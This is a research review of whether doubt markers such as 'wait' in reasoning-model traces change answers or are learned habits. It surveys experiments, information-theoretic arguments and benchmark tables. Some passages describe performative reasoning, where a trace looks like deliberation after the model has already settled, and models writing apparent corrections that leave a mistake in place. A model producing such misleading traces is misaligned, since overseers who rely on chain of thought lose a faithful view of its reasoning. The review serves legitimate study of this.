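# Whether expressions of doubt in AI reasoning are functional or performative

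## What the markers are and what it would mean for them to matter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. In much of it, the model takes a step, writes "wait" or "hmm" or "let me check", goes back over the step and carries on. Words and phrases like these are doubt markers, and they are very common. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that "Wait" appeared an average of 77 times per trace in a well-known set of 800 traces that researchers use to train other models.

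A doubt marker naturally reads as a sign that the model was unsure and so checked its work. Some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty rely on this reading by counting the marker words, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited, Not Invented*. Researchers disagree about whether the reading is right. The markers and the re-checking they introduce may change the answer and reflect real uncertainty inside the model, or they may be a style of writing the model picked up in training.

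### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token} = v \mid \text{question, text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

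The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The model never erases anything, so it can withdraw a mistake in a trace only by writing something later that overrides it.

The trace also works as a scratchpad because of how these models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information moves only up the stack. The computation for a later token can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of sequential steps therefore has to pass through the written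 text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said it was a sugar cube. A reasoning model first wrote down a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

Developers train models in stages, which they combine in different ways. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, often written by another model, then teaches it to imitate them, including their mannerisms. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely, without anyone grading the reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1*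 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and another, R1, that first learned from thousands of traces in a conversational style. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither part specifically rewarded the word "wait", but DeepSeek reported that its use rose suddenly during training and called this an "aha moment".

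### A slip and a re-check

Here is an invented trace. The question is how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24.

> I need 17 × 24. 17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 58. Adding them gives 398. Wait, let me check 17 × 4. 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68. So the total is 340 + 68 = 408.

The model then answers 408, which is right. Experiments can separate three things here: the word "wait", the arithmetic that fixed the mistake, and any state of doubt in the model. Saying that the model had doubts, so it wrote "wait" and fixed the mistake, combines all three.

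The word is the easiest to define, since a researcher only has to make a list, but the lists differ. Kim and colleagues use nine words, including "wait", "maybe", "actually" and "check". *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) uses about thirty, including "I", "Let", "Using" and "Like". Banning the longer list interferes with much ordinary prose, so two experiments described as removing the markers may have removed different things.

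Reflection is the passage in which the model re-examines earlier work, here the second calculation of 17 × 4. It needs no particular wording. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines it by position alone, as the text between one candidate answer and the next. In the pencil trace, it begins after 398 and ends at 408. The paper calls a reflection corrective when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, as here, and confirmatory when it leaves the answer unchanged. If the model had written 68 the first time, the same "Wait" and the same arithmetic would have been confirmatory, since the answer would have been 408 both before and after. The definition is easy to apply at scale, but it misses any re-checking a model does before its first candidate answer.

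Uncertainty inside the model is harder to measure because the text doesn't show it directly. One way to estimate it is to stop the trace just after "398" and let the model continue from there a hundred times. Suppose 60 continuations end at 398 and 40 at 408. Entropy measures this spread as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of continuations that end at answer $i$. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers, while a 99–1 split has 0.08.

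Another method, forced answering, cuts the trace at the same point and makes the model answer immediately. That would very likely give 398 nearly every time, because the model has just written it. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test. They cut successful traces at a candidate answer and had the model finish, and fewer than 0.5% of the traces ended on a different answer. So a model can look settled under one method and open to revision under another. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that read the likely answer from the model's internal activations without needing further text.

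Each of the three can occur without the others. Yu and colleagues blocked a model from using any word on their list and gave it a school arithmetic problem. The model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem, and changed its answer from 170 to 350. They count this as reflection without markers. But by any ordinary standard the sentence about a mistake expresses doubt, so in this case the ban removed only the listed words.

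"Wait" also appears where nothing is in doubt. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) sorted every "wait" in each trace by whether it came before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Those before the jump mostly open a reconsideration or develop the current idea further, as in "Wait, that's interesting. So ...", which expresses no doubt. Those after it are generally part of double-checking or summing up. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared how sentences begin before and after the step where the answer becomes stable, in three models. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the answer is already stable. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative" for text that reads like deliberation when the model's activations already reveal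 a confident answer.

### How large an effect, and of what kind

Every token in a reasoning trace becomes an input to the tokens after it, so "Wait" must alter the probabilities of what follows, as any other word or punctuation mark would. Showing that "Wait" has a causal effect is therefore not enough to show that the doubt it expresses is functional rather than performative.

Even punctuation can change a model's answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went token by token through answers from GPT-3.5, which predates reasoning models. At each position, they swapped in other tokens the model might well have written, let it continue many times, and recorded the outcomes. They found single tokens, including some punctuation marks, at which the outcome flipped, though they had expected most swaps to change only the wording. On one question,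 the continuations favoured the correct actress, Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token, then switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara. An experiment in which "Wait" occasionally flips an answer therefore doesn't show that "Wait" is special unless it also tests other words in the same position.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, in *Thought Branches* (2025), put a number on the effect of a whole sentence. They let the model continue many times from the point just before it, keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and compare the final answers with those reached when the original sentence stays in. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

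$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ without the sentence and $Q(a)$ the share with it. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) Suppose the pencil trace ends at 408 in 95% of continuations when "Wait, let me check 17 × 4" is present and in 50% when something else stands there, with 398 making up the rest. The divergence is then about 1.2 bits. If the sentence made no difference it would be zero.

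However, a low score may mean either that the check did not matter or that the model made it anyway a few lines later. With the sentence removed, the model might write "So 398 pencils", divide 398 by 17, get a result that is not a whole number, and find the mistake that way. *Thought Branches* reports that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after someone has removed it, and adds a second measure for the case where the content is absent from the entire trace.

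"Functional" can mean that a marker affects the answer or that it gives information about the model's uncertainty, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. After "398." the model might plausibly write "So", which leads towards announcing the answer, or "Wait", which leads towards another look. If that is its only effect, "Checking:" would work equally well, because it also creates an opening for a check. "Wait" might also have no effect on the answer and still be informative, because the model writes it more often when it is unsure. Deleting it would then not change the answer, but a person reading the trace would lose a signal of the model's uncertainty.

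### Four questions

Asking whether doubt markers are functional or performative therefore means asking at least four things. In terms of the pencil trace:

1. Does the word itself change the answer? Forbid "Wait", let the model write whatever it likes instead, and see whether it still reaches 408.
2. Does the re-checking change the answer? Take out the second calculation of 17 × 4, however the model introduces it, and see whether 398 stands.
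3. Does the word track uncertainty inside the model? See whether "Wait" is more frequent at points where the continuations split between 398 and 408 than at points where they agree.
4. Did the model learn the word because it helped? Go back through training and see whether "Wait" became common because it led to more right answers, or was already there in text that the model learned to imitate.

The answer to the last question can be "no" even when the answer to any of the others is "yes". If the pencil model learned from traces in which a re-check followed every "Wait", it could write "Wait" because it copied that pattern, without any reward ever having favoured the word. A re-check would still be the most probable continuation, and in doing it the model would find the slip and correct 398 to 408.

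Something similar shows up in OLMo-3, an open model whose intermediate training stages anyone can download. Kou and colleagues found "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during pretraining, and about 4 times per thousand after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces. They then gave the base model, which had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, partial solutions that were either correct or contained a planted arithmetic error. "Wait" appeared within two sentences in 47.1% of the cases with an error and 19.9% of those without. The model had picked up the word from its data, and its use of the word was already related to mistakes before reinforcement learning. But the rate on correct solutions shows that the signal was noisy, and a mistake in the text is not the same as uncertainty inside the model.

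A word can also become more common under a reward for right answers without helping to produce them. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each question 16 times and gives each attempt, as a whole, a single score based on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. If attempts in which the model re-checks its arithmetic tend to succeed, training makes a "Wait" in them more likely along with the arithmetic, whether or not the word contributed anything.

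Researchers take three views of expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues argue that writing doubt down helps the model reason, because a written sentence can steer the later text in a way that unwritten uncertainty cannot. Kang and colleagues supply much of the evidence for a second view, that expressed doubt is largely a learned habit and the model usually goes on to confirm the answer it already had. Yu and colleagues hold that the model really does check its answers but doesn't need the words of doubt to do so.

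These views overlap more than they seem to. Kim and colleagues call the writing of doubt a "linguistic habit" that a model can pick up from a few hundred examples, and they think such a habit can still be useful. Their disagreement with Yu and colleagues is sharper, and an experiment can test it by checking whether accuracy falls when a model can no longer write words that express doubt.

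## The view that writing doubt down helps the model reason

Sometimes a mistake in a trace leads to an impossible result that the model can react to, such as a negative length or two methods giving different volumes for the same solid. The pencil trace contains no such result. After "17 × 4 = 58", each step follows correctly from the one before, and 398 is a plausible number of pencils. A model that reacts only to visible contradictions will answer 398. Kim and colleagues call this silent divergence and base their case for expressed doubt on it.

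They call a correction reactive when an explicit error prompts it, and proactive when the model questions a step without a visible error. They used GPT-5 to find both kinds in correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. Six models from Alibaba's Qwen family that had no reasoning training corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly reactively. Four reasoning models corrected themselves much more often, and between 22% and 35% of their corrections were proactive.

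Ordinary models often fail to recover from a silent error. GPT-5 classified 58% of 9,644 wrong solutions from five Qwen models as having collapsed into loops, invented facts or incoherence. On a 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problem about boxes with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23, Qwen3-8B-Base was still restating the same identity at "Step 245". The same model solved the problem after fine-tuning on LIMO, a set of 800 reasoning traces in which "Wait" appears often.

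### The argument from information

Kim and colleagues call it *epistemic verbalization* when a model writes down its uncertainty about its own progress, as in "Wait, is that correct?" They treat "wait" as a common surface sign of this behaviour, though models can also express doubt in other words.

Their formal argument concerns the answer $Y$, the text $s_{t-1}$ (the question and everything written before step $t$), and a variable $Z_t$, which stands for the model's internal assessment of how reliable its path is. The mutual information between $Y$ and $Z_t$, given the text, is the amount by which learning $Z_t$ would on average reduce the entropy of the answer:

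$$I(Y; Z_t \mid s_{t-1}) = H(Y \mid s_{t-1}) - H(Y \mid s_{t-1}, Z_t)$$

Suppose a reader of the pencil trace has reached 398 and thinks 398 and 408 are equally likely to be correct, which is an entropy of 1 bit. The model's internal assessment is "fine" half the time and "suspect" half the time, and the written answer is right in 90% of "fine" cases and 10% of "suspect" ones. Seeing the assessment would reduce the reader's entropy to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the assessment and the correct answer is 0.53 bits.

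Kim and colleagues accept that a model may have such information inside it, but they call it "informationally inert" until the model writes it down, because the model draws each token from the text so far and $Z_t$ is not in that text. Once the model writes tokens $v_t$ that reveal $Z_t$, later steps can use them. Formally, the entropy of the answer given both the text and $v_t$ is no higher than its entropy given the text alone, and it is lower if $v_t$ carries information about $Z_t$.

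Within this framework they prove that even occasional verbalization brings the model back towards the right answer when no explicit error appears.

The inequality gives the view little support. Extra information cannot raise entropy on average, so the inequality holds on average for any token, including a comma. $Z_t$ is also a problem, because the model computes its internal states from the text by fixed arithmetic. Anyone with the text and the model's weights could work out $Z_t$ exactly, so strictly speaking it adds nothing to the text and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is above zero only for a reader who, like the one in the example, lacks the computing power to run the model.

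That reading of the argument is still sensible, since each later step in the trace is also limited to one pass through the layers. But it makes the claim more modest: writing "wait" saves later steps from having to reach the same assessment again. How much this helps depends on how the model is built and has to be measured by experiment.

### Do the words carry information about the answer?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, tried to measure how closely a model's internal state is related to the right answer. They ran six open reasoning models on 100 competition problems. For each token, they recorded the last-layer state from which the model produced it and compared that state with the same model's state when it reads the correct answer.

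Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X C K_Y C)$$

$K_X$ is a table of how similar $n$ sampled values of $X$ are to one another, $K_Y$ is the corresponding table for $Y$, $C$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The score is high when samples with similar values of $X$ also have similar values of $Y$. It measures dependence, but not in bits.

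The score stayed low and flat for most tokens but jumped at a few. Qian and colleagues counted a token as a peak if its score passed a standard threshold for outliers. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model, including "Wait", "Hmm", "So" and "Therefore". The corresponding models without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

This is evidence that some doubt markers appear at informative points, but not that writing them helps, because the information is already in the model's state before it writes "Wait". The peaks also occur at words that don't express doubt. In four of the models the frequent peak words were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay", and in another, QwQ-32B, they were "To", "the", "we" and "Let". The traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a cut-off at 512. If so, the measurements cover only the opening of traces that can run to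 thousands of tokens, and they miss much of the re-checking, which comes later.

Qian and colleagues also prove that the more information a model's states jointly hold about the answer, the tighter the limits on its error rate. But the theorem counts only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas a peak in the HSIC score could reflect information the earlier states already held.

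Kim and colleagues applied the method to the box problem. In the base model, the score fell to almost nothing soon after the model made a mistake, while in the fine-tuned model it stayed high. The score rose where the model was evaluating its work, as in "Wait, let me check", but not at a bare "Hmm". They interpret this as evidence that expressing uncertainty matters more than the particular word used. However, this is a single problem, and the base model spent most of it repeating itself. The repetition alone could have lowered the score.

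A word can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Oops, Wait* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. A reader could use "Wait" as a mild warning, although this is a correlation and the paper makes no causal claim.

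The proactive doubts were noisy too. Kim and colleagues sampled 320 responses that contained one, and GPT-5 judged that the model had really been on a wrong path at that point in only 24.4% of cases on average. Whether the doubt is informative depends on how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt, which the paper does not report. The doubt is a useful signal if that rate is much lower, say 5%, but carries no information if it is about the same. Kim and colleagues argue that a noisy alarm is better than a precise one that never goes off, which is reasonable if a needless re-check adds only some extra text and seldom spoils a right answer.

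### Does expressing doubt change the answer?

Kim and colleagues collected wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three sets of competition problems. They cut each solution 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and let the model continue, either directly or after an inserted sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With an inserted sentence, the model reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. Without one, it recovered from the 90% cut at a rate close to zero. The exact wording made little difference, and expressing doubt worked even without an instruction to check.

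So inserted doubt can change the answer. But the researchers did not compare it with a neutral sentence, such as "Let me continue", and any interruption might help a model that is stuck in a loop. They also inserted doubt only into solutions they knew to be wrong, so the sentence was a correct hint from outside, not an expression of the model's own $Z_t$. Because they left correct solutions alone, they could not measure how many of them the same sentence would have ruined.

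Qian and colleagues tested the effect of removing their peak words by setting the words' probability to zero while models worked on problems from three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell considerably, whereas banning an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect. However, they do not mention matching the two groups for frequency, which weakens the comparison. A model's vocabulary typically has more than 100,000 tokens, most of them rare in mathematics, and banning a token the model would never have written changes nothing. The peak words also included ordinary connectives. In a cleaned-up list of fifteen that Qian and colleagues used for another experiment, only "Hmm", "Wait" and "Maybe" clearly express doubt, and the rest include words such as "So", "First", "Then" and "Therefore". The experiment therefore shows that a group of common words used to organise reasoning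 matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the doubtful ones.

The decline was also uneven, and accuracy sometimes recovered as the list of banned words grew. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait". When Kim and colleagues banned nine doubt words, performance fell by around 10%. (Another version of their paper reports falls of 25% and 19% for two models trained on R1's traces.) "Hold on", "No, that's not quite right" and "Let me verify" took the place of the banned words. Kim and colleagues read these substitutions as evidence that the habit of doubting survived the ban, and that the experiment therefore understates the habit's value. The result also fits the idea that checking matters and the model can introduce it in many ways.

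Because a model can work around a list of banned words, Kim and colleagues turned to training. They had models rewrite the LIMO solutions with the original traces as hints, which produced correct reasoning with few expressions of doubt. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on the rewritten solutions. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME fell from 80% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% after fine-tuning on the original traces.

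Kim, Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in a follow-up paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). One training set held 800 correct responses that the model had written unaided, and the other held 800 that it had written after being shown the full solution. In a separate sample of 100 problems, showing the model the solution had cut the number of doubt words per response from about 183 to 9. The table gives percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

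| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| On unaided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| On responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The loss is large, and every training response was correct. But the responses differed in much more than doubt. Those written without the solution were about 12,000 tokens long, and those written with it were about 2,000. A model that can see the solution doesn't need to try approaches that fail, work out intermediate results at length or re-check anything. A student model that copies the short style loses all of this along with the doubt. The result therefore shows that something in the longer traces is valuable, but not that it is the doubt.

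In a more direct experiment in the follow-up, Kim and colleagues trained the same 7B model with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, but penalised every use of ten doubt words, even in successful attempts. Responses became shorter and less accurate than in ordinary training. This is their best evidence of causation, because the penalty applied to the words themselves. But a model that learns to avoid "wait" may also learn to avoid the re-check that usually follows it, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the word from the effect of losing the re-check.

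The follow-up also found a limit to the benefit. On a chemistry dataset with only six types of question, a training method that made responses shorter and less doubtful improved accuracy. In mathematics, the same method did well with up to 128 training problems and fell behind at 512. The researchers conclude that expressed doubt is largely redundant on familiar, repetitive tasks and becomes more useful as problems grow more varied.

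### What has to pass through a written word

The claim that unwritten uncertainty has no effect is too strong. If the uncertainty $Z_t$ did not influence what the model writes next, it could never cause the model to write "wait", and the word could not express that uncertainty.

Internal states also remain available after the model has written a token, because higher layers at later positions can access them through the attention mechanism. For example, if layer 20 of a 32-layer model produces a signal that 58 looks wrong as the model writes "398", layers 21 to 32 can use that signal at every later position. They can make "Wait" or "68" more likely, or lead the model to redo the multiplication without comment.

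Each time a later position reads an earlier state, the result is at least one layer higher. In a 32-layer model, a chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token can therefore be at most 32 layers long, however many tokens the model writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this limit for transformers in general. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) turns it into a measure of the longest chain of computation a network can run between readable steps.

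The layer in which a doubt forms therefore matters. If it forms in layer 5, later positions can use it in the remaining 27 layers, even if the model never writes it down. If it forms in layer 32, the last layer, it can affect only the choice of the next token. Even then, the model can detect the problem again at a later position, because the text still contains "17 × 4 = 58".

Suppose that doubt forms in layer 20 of a 32-layer model and that re-checking 17 × 4 takes another 30 layers of computation. Only 12 layers are left, so the model has to write down an intermediate result, such as "10 × 4 = 40", but it can do that without expressing any doubt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates can solve.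 Without written steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems. The proof does not require any of the steps to express doubt.

When a model writes "Wait", the token enters at the first layer, so every layer at the following positions can use it, including the early layers that an unwritten doubt in layer 20 can't reach. But one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, and *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that a token holds only part of the information in the state that produced it. "Wait" may signal that something needs another look, but the model still has to find the mistake by going back to the earlier text and the states it computed there.

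Changing a model's internal state just before it writes "wait" can change the reasoning that follows. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces for internal features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". They then added or subtracted single features while the model worked on a problem about finding three primes that sum to 100, starting just before its first "wait". Adding one feature produced a string of "I don't know". Adding another made the model finish with a final answer, and subtracting that same feature made it produce a question about whether there was another possibility. The text before the intervention was the same each time, so the change in the internal state must have caused the difference. However, the added vector was up to one and a half times as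 long as the state itself, so the experiment does not show how strongly these features act in normal use. Stronger doubt also did not reliably lead to better answers. On 100 problems with a baseline accuracy of 81%, three of the four features tested left accuracy between 79% and 84%, and the fourth reduced it to 61%.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. On multiple-choice questions, Huginn moved towards one answer and then abandoned it in 32% of cases, without writing any text, and this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%. A standard transformer, by contrast, has to write when a re-check needs more layers than it has left, but any words that carry the intermediate results will do, whether or not they express doubt.

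## The view that expressed doubt is a learned habit

The re-check in the pencil trace finds a mistake, but most re-checks in real traces do not. Their low success rate is the main evidence that doubt markers are a stylistic habit copied from the traces a model was trained on.

Researchers noticed the repetition soon after the first reasoning models appeared. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) reported that among responses containing a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) stated the view most broadly in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that "hmm", "aha!" and "wait a minute" make a trace look like human rough work, but that this resemblance is little evidence that the words do the same job for a model as for a person. Models may simply be imitating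 routines found in human writing.

### What follows the first answer

Kang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They ran eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model attempted every AIME problem 32 times and the problems in the larger sets one to four times, producing 3,427 traces per model.

Another language model then read each trace line by line and listed every candidate answer. A line counted if it stated what the problem asked for or left only a trivial last step. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of a number, a line giving the number as 7,000,456 counts as the answer 456. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%. Because they checked only extracted candidates, they could not find any that the model had missed.

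A program marked each candidate answer right or wrong, and the researchers compared each one with the next. Besides confirmatory and corrective reflections, they distinguished two other types, which replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one or a right answer with a wrong one.

More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory across models and benchmarks, and corrective reflections usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, the easiest set, and 3.7 on AIME 2025, one of the hardest. If doubt about the answer were driving the re-checks, models would probably re-check more on harder problems.

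More recent models show a similar pattern. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models by making them answer at successive points in their traces. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, and between 41% and 74% of the reasoning, depending on the model, came after accuracy had peaked. Final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak, but that probably overstates the harm, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Accuracy would seem to fall even if it had stayed level.

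### How training could teach a habit of little use

Models trained on traces with more reflection do better, which is puzzling if reflection achieves so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that wrote the trace finish each version with a final response. They then trimmed the six resulting training sets to 28 million tokens each. Because traces cut later were longer, the first set covered 6,754 problems and the sixth only 3,405.

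They then fine-tuned two ordinary models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on each set. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the sixth set were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for only 0.3 (about 7%), although the models trained on the sixth set wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, and reflection accounted for 1.15 (about 30%).

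This suggests how a habit with little use at run time could spread. A developer who chooses training data by the accuracy it produces will prefer traces with more reflection. The model will then copy the reflections along with whatever in those traces improved its first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from seeing several approaches to the same problem, though they did not test this. The models may instead have learned to check more before giving a first answer. The part of the trace before that answer hardly changed in length, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

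In a second experiment, they tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace that contained a correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They trained models on one trace per problem and varied the share of traces with corrections from zero to 100%. Accuracy barely changed, and the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% with no trend. The models learned to write reflections, but seeing more successful corrections did not make them better at correcting. In the two models that Kang and colleagues examined, the gains from reinforcement learning also came almost entirely from better first answers.

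Training text can help even when its content is wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues describe models that learned to find paths through mazes from step-by-step records of a search algorithm. When the researchers paired each maze with the record for a different one, accuracy stayed high or improved. However, the records contained no expressions of doubt, and the result concerns what a model can learn from. A model trained on meaningful checks may still use them.

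### Checks before the first answer

Suppose the pencil model had written "Wait, let me check 17 × 4" after 58, before adding anything up. It would have corrected 58 to 68 and given 408 as its first candidate. Kang and colleagues' method would then have recorded a correct first answer and no corrective reflection. Some first answers may therefore be correct because the model re-checked its work before giving them.

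Checks of this kind are common. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps in 1,260 traces relate to one another, and found that reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a final answer 6.1 times. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were right. Many corrections therefore replaced a step that was already right, but on balance they helped. The replacements were also four times as likely as the originals to feed into a correct final answer. Language models did most of the labelling, and in a test the links they identified between steps matched human labels only moderately well (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

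Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 divide the reflective steps in traces into "rechecks", which verify an earlier result, and "rethinks", which change the approach. Between 40% and 58% of reflections by Qwen3-8B were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of those confirmed the earlier result. This extends Kang and colleagues' pattern to checks made during the reasoning. However, when Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from another set of competition problems, GPT-5 judged roughly three in ten necessary because they found or corrected an error. The paper does not explain the difference. The share of useful checks evidently depends on the problems and on how the checks are labelled, and neither figure includes rethinks.

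Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further and argue that later solutions often do harm. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they excluded cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. In 15.5% of the remaining cases, the later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in 5.4% they turned a wrong answer into a right one. In Kang and colleagues' results for the same model and benchmark, however, accuracy rose from 67.9% for the first answer to 70.8% for the final one. Across their data, final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Jiang and colleagues divide traces into whole solutions rather than candidate answers, which may account for some of the disagreement.

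Another of their experiments most clearly suggests that the value of re-checking depends on when it happens. They found mistakes that Qwen3-8B had made early in its traces and inserted text at various later points saying there was an error. When the text came during the model's first solution, the model actually fixed the mistake in 67.1% of cases. When it came during later solutions, the model changed the wording but kept relying on the mistake in 64.2% of cases, and left the mistake alone in another 31.1%. So once the model has an answer, it can write text that looks like a correction but doesn't fix the mistake.

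Changes of approach are associated with wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that they are useless. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found such shifts in about 6.3% of traces, mostly from small models they had trained themselves. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Adjusting for differences between problems reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. But even on the same problem, a model is more likely to change its approach when the first one is going badly, so the trouble may cause the shift rather than the reverse.

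### The proofreader reply

A proofreader who finds an error on one page in fifty confirms the other forty-nine, and may still be well worth paying. The share of checks that confirm depends largely on how many errors there were to find. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong before a check, $d$ the probability that the check repairs a wrong answer, and $f$ the probability that it spoils a right one. The check then changes accuracy by

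$$p\,d - (1-p)\,f$$

*REIN* (2026) reports results for a model trained to review its own drafts and to abstain when they are unreliable. Of 3,201 drafts, 747 were wrong ($p$ = 23.3%). The review corrected only 82 of these ($d$ = 11.0%) and introduced errors into 22 of the 2,454 correct drafts ($f$ = 0.9%). Accuracy rose by about 1.9 points, even though only 2.6% of the reviews were corrective and most of the wrong drafts stayed wrong.

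The same reasoning applies to Kang and colleagues' finding that at most 2% of reflections were corrective. Their averages imply that the 3,427 traces from Qwen3-8B contained roughly 13,700 reflections but only about 735 wrong first answers. A perfect checker that wrote the same number of reflections would fix each wrong answer once, so only about 5% of its reflections would be corrective. A rate of up to 2% is well short of perfect, but much closer to it than it first appears.

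Gains of a few points also look larger as a share of the errors in the first answers. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first answer to 84.7% at the end, which cut its error rate by nearly a fifth, from 18.8% to 15.3%. Across the eight models, the reduction ranged from 7% to 19%. The table below breaks down Qwen3-8B's results.

| Benchmark | Candidate answers per trace | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net reduction in errors |
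|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 6.1 | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28% |
| AMC | 5.8 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2% |
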